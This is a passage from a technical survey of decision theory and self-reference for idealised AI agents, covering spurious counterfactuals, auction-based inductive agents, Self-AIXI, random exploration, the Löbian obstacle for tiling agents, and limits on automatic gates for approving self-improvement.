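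This is the learned counterpart of a spurious proof. The agent's experience never contradicts its estimate, just as the proof-based agent's conditional about an action it didn't take was true. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, credit Garrabrant with pointing out that such an agent fails because of counterfactuals, and build a different kind of learner.

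### Hypotheses that bid for the decision

Their agent faces a sequence of decision problems and observes only the reward of the option it takes. The theory assigns no reward at all to the other options. For each problem, a *hypothesis* recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The hypotheses are all the programs that run within some time limit. The agent also makes an estimate of its reward each time it chooses, and it is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

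- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. The agent has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendation, and the total reward in those tests must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

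An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis has an account and bids up to the reward it predicts, but never more than its balance. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that predicts too high a reward loses money whenever it wins, and soon has none left to bid. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round. The total paid to each one grows without limit, so even a hypothesis with a bad record keeps getting new chances, but the allowances shrink fast enough that the amount paid out per round tends to zero.

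The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, so a hypothesis can't run the agent to find out its choice. Except in special cases, such as when the agent's estimate settles at the maximum reward, no program within the hypotheses' time limit can compute what the agent does.

In a version of the five-and-ten problem where taking the five gives a reward of 0.5 and taking the ten gives 1, one possible hypothesis always recommends the ten and promises a reward of 1.

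1. Whenever the agent follows this hypothesis, it gets exactly what the hypothesis promised, so no test ever counts against it.
2. By coverage, the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore 1.
3. Its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average in the long run, so its average reward approaches 1.
4. The five pays only 0.5, so the fraction of rounds in which the agent takes the five approaches zero.

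In this auction, a hypothesis can influence the choice only by recommending an option and promising a reward for it, so a spurious belief such as "the ten pays nothing" cannot affect the choice. A hypothesis that recommends the five and promises its true reward of 0.5 loses to the bid of 1, and one that promises 1 for the five runs out of money.

The guarantee concerns only the long-run average. It allows the agent to take the five infinitely often, provided it does so increasingly rarely, and sets no deadline for improvement. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n for the hypothesis in place i on the list. Suppose the first nine hypotheses recommend the five and promise 0.5, and the tenth is the first to recommend the ten. The tenth can't outbid the others until its allowances add up to 0.5, so the agent takes the five for about 3 × 10²¹ rounds.

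### What the auction does with predictors and other players

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a problem designed to contradict any prediction the agent makes about its own choice. A safe option pays 0.5. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew it would take the safe option would know that the risky one was worth 1, and would switch. If it knew it would take the risky option, it would know that option was worth 0, and would switch back. The auction avoids this difficulty because the hypothesis that recommends the safe option and estimates its reward at 0.5 is always correct. The fraction of rounds in which the agent takes the risky option tends to zero.

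This agent does badly by the standard used in most theories of learning, which is low *regret*. Regret is how much more the agent would have earned from another option. Here it is 0.5 in every round whichever option the agent takes, so no deterministic agent can keep its regret low. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that low regret is the wrong standard. This seems right, since the agent never gets more than 0.5 whatever it does, and the extra 0.5 is available only from an option it doesn't choose.

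In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take one box, because the hypothesis "take one box and get the million" proves correct when the agent acts on it. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two such agents can learn to cooperate even though each considers only its reward in the current round. Cooperation can last if each agent tests the hypothesis "defect and get 3" in rounds when the other also defects, so that the test brings only 1. But the criterion doesn't determine which pattern of play they learn. They can come arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each of them more than 1 on average, such as one in which both cooperate two thirds of the time and only the first defects in the remaining third, for averages of about 2.33 and 1.33.

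### Self-AIXI

When decisions come in sequence, the value of an action depends on what the agent does next. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, searches through all its possible future actions and their results in every computable environment, giving simpler environments more weight. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues replace most of that search with a prediction of the agent's own behaviour. Their agent, Self-AIXI, assigns probabilities to possible environments and to the policies it might be following. To evaluate an action, it predicts the results and its own later actions, then averages the total reward over these predictions. It takes the action with the highest value and treats that action as new evidence about its own policy.

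Suppose every day the agent can leave with $6 or wait. If it waits, it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows these payoffs and is unsure only about what it will do.

If the agent expects to take either bill with equal probability, it values waiting at 7.5, so it waits. It then compares the two bills directly and takes the ten. After seeing itself do this for several days, it predicts that it will take the ten, and the value it assigns to waiting rises towards 10. The agent learns from experience what AIXI would have found by planning two steps ahead.

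But if it starts out 90 per cent sure that it would take the five, it expects only 5.5 dollars from waiting, so it leaves with 6 and never sees itself choose between the bills. Unless its hypotheses connect that choice with something it does observe, nothing corrects the prediction, and it gives up 4 dollars every day. The false belief is only about the agent's own behaviour, in a situation it avoids because of that belief.

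Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's, but only under an assumption that rules out such cases. Roughly, the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible must not be much larger after actions it avoids than after the action it takes. They conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies this except in exotic cases. The agent's own policy must also be among those it considers, which a reflective oracle can ensure. In experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI did better than one of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two. This suggests that self-prediction can reduce the planning an agent needs, but it doesn't show that the assumption generally holds.

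### Treating one's own actions as data

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it learns nothing about the rest of the world from observing its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues instead give the agent joint beliefs about whole universes. They prove that the two designs behave identically if the agent's beliefs about itself and the environment are independent at the start.

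Applying Solomonoff's predictor to the whole record of actions, observations and rewards is a direct way to get joint beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They test it in a very simple environment, where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. For some sequences of actions, the agent never reliably learns this rule. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards falls to zero, whereas the probability AIXI gives stays above a fixed positive number. The cause is a failure that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane found in the ordinary Solomonoff predictor. Here, the agent's actions take the odd positions in the sequence and the rewards take the even ones.

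The agent uses more computing power than any of its hypotheses, so its own actions may follow a pattern that none of them contains. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. Only an uncomputable sequence of actions can cause the failure, so an agent that took action 1 every time would be safe. But joint AIXI is itself uncomputable, and nobody knows whether its choices would ever produce such a sequence.

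Solomonoff's predictor gives the possible next symbols a total probability below 1, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes part of the problem, because the agent then learns every deterministic environment that keeps producing output, whatever actions an adversary chooses. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments with chance events, but leave the question open. They regard reflective oracles as an excellent solution, since the agent then belongs to its own class of hypotheses and has no reason to treat its actions as an adversary's.

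Meulemans and colleagues point out an odd consequence of belonging to that class. An agent's policy depends on its initial beliefs and is also part of the universe the agent is trying to learn, so changing those beliefs changes the truth they are supposed to converge to.

### Random exploration

The usual way to correct an agent's beliefs about actions it avoids is to make it occasionally take those actions at random. An agent that always takes the five because it thinks the ten is worthless will discover its mistake the first time it takes the ten. If it then takes the ten in 99 rounds out of 100 and the five in the other, it averages 9.95 per round.

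To avoid incurring this loss forever, the agent can explore less and less often, but it must not reduce exploration too quickly. If it explores in round n with probability 1/n², starting from round 2, the probability that it never explores is the product of all the factors 1 − 1/n². This product is exactly 1/2, so half of such agents take the five forever. With a probability of 1/n instead, the agent is certain to explore eventually, and it explores only about 13 times on average in the first million rounds.

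Some mistakes can't be repaired. Catt and colleagues cite a result showing that agents which meet some strong standards of long-run optimality die with certainty. To be sure that no better policy exists, such an agent has to keep trying actions, including ones that destroy it.

Exploration can also mislead an agent when the environment responds to its policy. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds 5 and the closed box holds either 10 or nothing. An agent that takes only the closed box 99 per cent of the time averages 9.9 when it does so and 14.9 when it explores by taking both. It therefore switches to taking both. The predictor then almost always leaves the closed box empty, and the agent ends up with about 5. Its estimates accurately measured the value of occasionally taking both boxes while the predictor still expected it to take one.

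The auction avoids this mistake because its tests are part of the agent's deterministic policy. A predictor that knows the program can foresee in which round the agent will test taking both boxes. It leaves the closed box empty in that round, so the test yields only 5.

Oesterheld and colleagues accept that an agent could achieve low regret in their adversarial offer by randomising, provided that the environment can't predict the random choices. They still object to a theory that requires rational agents to randomise, because keeping regret low can mean giving up reward. In Bell and colleagues' example where the ratifiable policy gives a reward of −24, an agent that follows this policy has no regret, because the other action would have given −25. But mixing the two actions almost equally would have given about 0.5.

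### A perfect predictor with false beliefs

Even perfect self-prediction doesn't correct beliefs about actions that the agent never takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent's hypotheses contain a grain of truth about the actual universe, including the agent itself, its predictions converge to the truth. But they converge along the history that actually occurs. In games, such agents approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, state its two conditions for agents that use learned models:

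- Each agent's policy is a best response according to its own model.
- Each agent's model is exactly right about the histories that the agents' policies actually produce.

Neither condition requires the model to be accurate about anything else. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent is in a subjective embedded equilibrium if it predicts that it will take the five and get 5, and believes that taking the ten would get it nothing. It takes the five, gets 5, and is right about everything it observes.

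Weis and colleagues study a learning method that can reach such a state. A *sequence model*, a network that predicts what comes next in a record, predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards. Let p(a) be the probability that the model gives to action a, and Q(a) the total reward it predicts after that action. The agent takes action a with a probability proportional to

p(a) · exp(βQ(a)),

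where β is a positive constant that sets how strongly the agent favours actions with high predicted rewards. The researchers then retrain the model on the new record, so that it learns to predict the improved behaviour, and repeat the process.

If the model predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly, the agent takes each action with probability p(a). The factor exp(βQ(a)) must then be the same for every action the agent ever takes, so those actions must all have the same predicted reward. In the five-and-ten problem, a perfect model can't give both bills positive probability, because it would have learned from experience to predict twice the reward for the ten. The model can therefore be perfect only if the agent always takes the ten or always takes the five, and it is equally accurate in both states. To show that any such state counts as a subjective embedded equilibrium, Weis and colleagues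 let the model predict the lowest possible reward for every action the agent never takes, which no observation contradicts.

Whether an agent keeps taking the five depends on what it believes before it stops trying the ten. Suppose β is 1, payoffs are in dollars, and the model gives the ten a probability of 1 per cent. If it correctly predicts a reward of 10, a single step raises that probability to 60 per cent. If it predicts 0, the step lowers it to about 0.007 per cent. The agent then takes the ten about once in 15,000 rounds, so the next round of training has almost no data to correct the error.

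A perfect model may also be unattainable. Weis and colleagues call a state a *predictive equilibrium* if no available model would predict the resulting behaviour better. For neural networks, they can't guarantee that one exists, because a small change in behaviour may make a very different model the best predictor. They use Brouwer's theorem to prove the weaker result that if the training gradients vary continuously, there is a state that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

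Weis and colleagues had learning agents play a prisoner's dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. The agents played half their games against each other and half against simple strategies chosen at random, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to cooperate with each other, but learned to defect when the researchers removed the simple strategies or told them whom they were playing. Weis and colleagues propose that an agent that has to work out its opponent's strategy adapts during the game, and its opponent can use this to push it towards cooperation. When both agents do so, both become more cooperative. The same pattern of results appeared with a standard learning method that has no model of its own actions, so the cooperation can't be attributed to self-prediction.

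## Deciding whether to trust one's own proofs

An agent that acts only on proofs also has to decide how far to trust them. This matters most when it can hand its decisions over to another program. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn. It calls them *tiling* agents because the design repeats like tiles.

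### A successor with the same rule

Let T be the agent's proof system, for example PA, and let G be the sentence "no disaster ever happens". The agent takes an action b only if it finds a proof in T of b → G, where b also stands for the sentence that the agent takes that action. Spurious proofs are harmless here because the agent makes the premise true by acting.

Suppose that one of its actions is to hand over to a successor, which uses the same rule and the same T but has more computing time. The agent can't predict what the successor will do, and if it could, it would have little reason to hand over. To approve the handover, it might reason as follows:

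1. According to its code, the successor takes an action c only if T proves c → G. So if the successor takes c, then □(c → G).
2. The agent needs to conclude that c → G. For this, T must prove □(c → G) → (c → G), which means "if my system proves that c is safe, then c is safe".
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves c → G.

The agent would therefore need a separate proof of safety for every action it can't rule out, which is the work it wanted to leave to the successor. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. Anyone who trusts T can see that the handover is as safe as the agent's own decisions, but the agent can't prove it in T.

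The obstacle also arises if the agent keeps running, because its later self is also a successor. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, notes that most logical agents with a strong safety requirement would destroy themselves, since they can't prove that they will be safe in the future.

### Successors with weaker systems

An agent can trust a weaker system than its own. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with the extra axioms "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉. But after 100 handovers the current agent uses PA, and it can't approve another successor that uses PA. Each successor can also prove less than the one before, even though the process is meant to produce better agents.

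A construction named after Marcello Herreshoff, "Marcello's waterfall", avoids running out. It uses an endless list of systems W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, in which each trusts the next. We can build such a list by letting Wₙ be PA with the following axiom for every φ:

if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then (if Wₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

PA can check any particular n, so if ZFC is consistent, Wₙ trusts Wₙ₊₁ completely. It may seem that such a list must be inconsistent, but it isn't:

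1. Suppose some n did code a contradiction in ZFC. The extra axioms of Wₙ would then have a false premise, and Wₙ would prove only what PA proves. The system before it would be right to trust it, and so on back to W₀.
2. ZFC can carry out this argument. It therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, W₀ is consistent.
3. Now suppose W₀ is inconsistent. ZFC can check the contradiction, so by step 2 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent.
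4. So if ZFC is consistent, W₀ is consistent too. The same argument covers every other Wₙ.

The waterfall fails on a different problem, the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button at some point. Each agent can press it now or leave it to a successor. The successor will act only on a proof in its own system that the button gets pressed. The agent trusts that system, so it can prove that the button will get pressed even if it leaves the task to the successor. Every successor can reason the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

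W₀ has then proved something false, although it is consistent. It also proves that some n codes a contradiction in ZFC. At such an n the trust would stop, and the agent there would have to press the button itself. The agents are in effect relying on a last agent that doesn't exist. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a modified version called the consistency waterfall avoids the paradox, but like the original it requires the agent to change its system at every step, so the agent would rewrite itself every time it examined its own code.

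### Trust that falls one step short

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other proposal, *parametric polymorphism* (later "model polymorphism"), lets an agent approve a successor with exactly the same system. The system has an extra symbol κ, which stands for some natural number but doesn't specify which. In simplified form, the system is PA with this axiom for every formula φ(κ):

if κ > 0 and this system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

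The system therefore trusts its own theorems, but only after lowering κ by one. It is sound for every κ because the axioms are trivially true for κ = 0, and if all theorems are true for κ = n, the axioms are true for κ = n + 1.

Suppose that at step t the agent acts only if it has proved that no disaster will occur from step t to step t + κ. It wants to take an action that is safe at step t and leave the next decision to a copy of itself.

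1. The copy will act only on a proof that there is no disaster from step t + 1 to step t + 1 + κ.
2. If κ > 0, the agent may infer this with κ − 1 in place of κ. There is then no disaster from step t + 1 to step t + κ.
3. The agent has checked step t itself, so there is no disaster from step t to step t + κ.
4. If κ = 0, only step t matters, and the agent has checked it.

The agent can approve the copy, and the copy can approve another in the same way. A comment on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that an agent of this kind never learns anything about κ and can always tile, even though it might seem that κ must eventually run out. The proof holds for every value of κ, so we can conclude from outside that no disaster ever happens.

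This agent doesn't procrastinate either. If its goal is that someone presses the button between step t and step t + κ, it has to allow for κ = 0, so it presses the button at once. But it trusts itself only on goals of a suitable form. If the goal is "no disaster ever happens", lowering κ doesn't change the goal, but the agent may infer the goal only if κ > 0, which it can't prove.

### Imitating a copy

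*Vingean Reflection* uses the *imitation problem* to show what is still missing. An agent faces a difficult decision and sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, take action *a*. The agent can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions. It could save a lot of work by taking *a* too.

An agent with the original rule can't do this, since it knows □(a → G) but needs a → G. A waterfall agent could imitate one of its successors, but not an exact copy. The polymorphic agent also fails. Its copy has proved that a is safe from step t to step t + κ, but the agent's axiom lets it infer this only with κ − 1 in place of κ. If κ = 0, it can infer nothing, even about the current step. The agent can therefore trust a copy's next decision, but not the one both are making now.

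One commenter thought that an agent shouldn't imitate its copy on these grounds. Suppose a perfect predictor tells the agent that it will soon take action *a*. The agent concludes that it must have proved that *a* is safe, and takes *a*, although nobody has checked that *a* is safe and the predictor could have named any action. The post's author replied that the copy must have decided on its own, or at least that any chain of imitation must start with someone who did. That condition seems right, and it requires the agent to know how its copy reached the decision.

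A related problem arises when an agent proves a difficult theorem φ, writes it in a notebook, and finds the note a week later. The agent can infer that it once proved φ (□φ), but it can't infer φ from □φ. Nik Weaver proposed that the agent should act the same way on φ, □φ, □□φ and so on, without a rule for inferring one from another. This solves the notebook problem but not the imitation problem, because the agent can't tell from watching its copy how many boxes to use. It also doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle.

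### Changing the logic of knowledge and belief

Philosophers and game theorists usually model reasoners with logics of knowledge and belief instead of proof systems. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that the most common of these logics have the same problem if the reasoner can form sentences about its own beliefs. The standard logic of belief, KD45, includes *positive introspection* (an agent that believes φ believes that it believes φ), which is enough to derive Löb's theorem with belief in place of provability. KD45 also assumes that the agent believes every theorem and believes no contradiction. The agent therefore believes that its beliefs are consistent. By the argument that derives Gödel's second theorem from Löb's, it must then believe a contradiction after all.

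The standard logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, also fail. They assume Kφ → φ for every φ, so adding Löb's theorem would make the agent know every φ.

Ahrenbach's two replacements keep the principles that knowledge is true and beliefs are consistent. They drop positive introspection, so an agent can know φ without knowing that it knows φ. They also drop *negative introspection*, by which an agent that doesn't know φ knows that it doesn't. In place of these two principles, one logic requires an agent that believes φ to consider it possible that it knows φ. The other requires only that the agent's evidence leaves this possible.

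These changes block the derivation of Löb's theorem, but a shorter argument that Richard Montague published in 1963 still works. Let N be the sentence "the agent does not know N".

1. If the agent knows N, then N is true, and so the agent doesn't know N. It therefore doesn't know N.
2. That is what N expresses, so N is a theorem.
3. In both of Ahrenbach's logics the agent knows every theorem, so it knows N. This contradicts step 1.

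The argument uses neither kind of introspection. Ahrenbach's counterexample to Löb's theorem doesn't rule out the argument, because the counterexample is a model with no such self-referential sentence. His logics are therefore safe only for agents that can't form N, but he designed them for agents that can reason about such sentences. Making the logics safe for those agents would also require restricting the principle that knowledge is true or the principle that the agent knows every theorem.

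A designer can't drop positive introspection for an agent whose knowledge consists of PA proofs, because PA proves □φ → □□φ.

### Agents that compare expected payoffs

An agent can also avoid the obstacle by not requiring proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected payoff. Here trust means that the agent doesn't prefer to modify its later decisions when given the chance.

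Their first result concerns an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy in advance. They assume that the payoff depends only on outward behaviour. Every policy that involves self-modification then has a counterpart that behaves the same without it and has the same expected payoff, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every decision, so the agent never has to trust a decision it hasn't worked out.

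In the second result, an updateless agent chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but means it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice. Its memory of the first choice is erased, but it knows which try it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it presses red on the other try, red has an expected value of $4.50 and green only $1, so it presses red. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself. To rule this out, Demski and colleagues assume that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each action in that policy to be at least as good as its own action. They call this "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

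### Checking each change separately

An agent could check every proposed change to its program before accepting it, instead of trusting a successor in general. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether an automatic gate could approve every real improvement and nothing else. Their simplest score gives a program 1 if it returns 1 on the input 0, and 0 if it returns anything else or runs forever. A gate V(p, q) must always halt, and should approve q as a replacement for p if and only if q has the higher score.

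No such gate V exists. Let p be a program that returns 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a program q that runs V(p, q) on its own text and returns 0 if V approves it and 1 if V rejects it. V is therefore wrong in both cases, since q is no improvement on p if V approves it and is an improvement if V rejects it. The construction is the same as for the program that reverses its forecast, except that q reverses a verdict.

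Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. They also prove that several weaker demands are impossible to meet:

- A gate might only have to find *one* improvement in a list of proposals if there is any, and might be allowed to read the code that generates the list. But that code can propose a program that scores 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, with only worthless programs after it.
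- A gate might toss coins and be wrong up to a third of the time. But a deterministic program could go through all the possible coin tosses and take the more likely verdict, which would always be correct.

Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists.

A gate can succeed if the score counts only what a program returns within a fixed number of steps, and if the list of proposals is finite and each takes limited time to generate. The gate then runs every proposal. The program q no longer causes trouble, because it has to run the gate, which takes longer than the time limit, so q scores 0.

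The guarantee covers only the limited score, which can rise while the real score falls. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so its limited score is 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task and breaks another. After five updates, the limited score has risen to 5 and the number of tasks solved has fallen to five, although every update met the gate's standard. No program here refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

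An agent could also accept a change only with a proof that it is an improvement, as in the Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. If the proof system is sound, the agent never accepts a bad change under this rule, but it misses infinitely many good ones. Proving that q improves on p requires proving that p doesn't return 1. This may mean proving that p runs forever, and no sound system can prove this for every program that runs forever. The rule also assumes that the proof system is sound. If the proposed program will use the same rule to approve further changes, proving that it is an improvement can require the agent to trust that rule, so the agent faces the Löbian obstacle again.

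### Does PA prove its own consistency after all?

Everyone in this literature accepts that PA can't prove its own consistency, but Artemov (2026) argues in *Provability of Consistency* that this misreads Gödel. PA can't prove the sentence Con(PA), which states that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. But PA's axioms also hold in structures that contain extra, "non-standard" numbers after all the ordinary ones. Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is stronger than consistency as David Hilbert understood it, which concerned only real, finite proofs.

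Artemov replaces Con(PA) with an infinite series of sentences. The nth sentence, Consistent(n), states that the number n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. PA proves each of these separately. He adds a *selector proof*, which consists of a program s and a single PA proof that, for every x, s(x) is a PA proof of Consistent(x).

Given a proof, s computes how complex its formulas are. PA can't define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity. Using the definition for that complexity, s shows that every line of the proof is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, the proof doesn't end in it. This doesn't contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and Artemov agrees that PA doesn't prove Con(PA).

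Con(PA) would be enough for the agent to approve its successor if the world is a program and a computation can check each step for a disaster. Suppose PA proved that action c is safe, but the successor took c and a disaster followed. PA could also prove that both events occurred by tracing the computation, so PA would be inconsistent.

The selector proof gives less. It establishes in PA that

for every x, □Consistent(x),

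but the agent needs the same statement without the box. To remove the box, it would have to assume that whatever PA proves is true, which is the assumption it was trying to justify.

Artemov's other tool is more useful here. For any particular text t, PA proves "if t is a proof of φ, then φ". If t is a proof of φ, PA can prove φ by the same steps, and if it isn't, PA can prove that it isn't, and the implication follows. So an agent can act on any proof it has in front of it. This solves the notebook problem if the agent writes down the whole proof, and the imitation problem if the copy hands its proof over. Checking a proof is usually far quicker than finding one. But the agent has to review every decision, and it can't approve decisions before their proofs exist.

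The selector proof also may not provide much assurance by itself. Artemov describes a trivial selector that checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the selector writes out that calculation as a proof of Consistent(x). If it does, the selector derives Consistent(x) from the contradiction. PA proves that this selector always works too, but it would work just as well if PA were inconsistent. Artemov excludes it because it isn't based on a genuine argument for consistency, and replies that Gödel's theorem needs a similar judgement about which formula really expresses consistency. That reply is fair in a dispute about the meaning of "consistency", but it doesn't help the agent, whose rule responds to what PA proves and not to the argument behind the proof.

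Artemov claims that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves, because a formal system can certify its "actual derivations". This is correct for derivations that already exist. However, PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), the first step up from PA. This limit on his method matters for successors with more powerful axioms.
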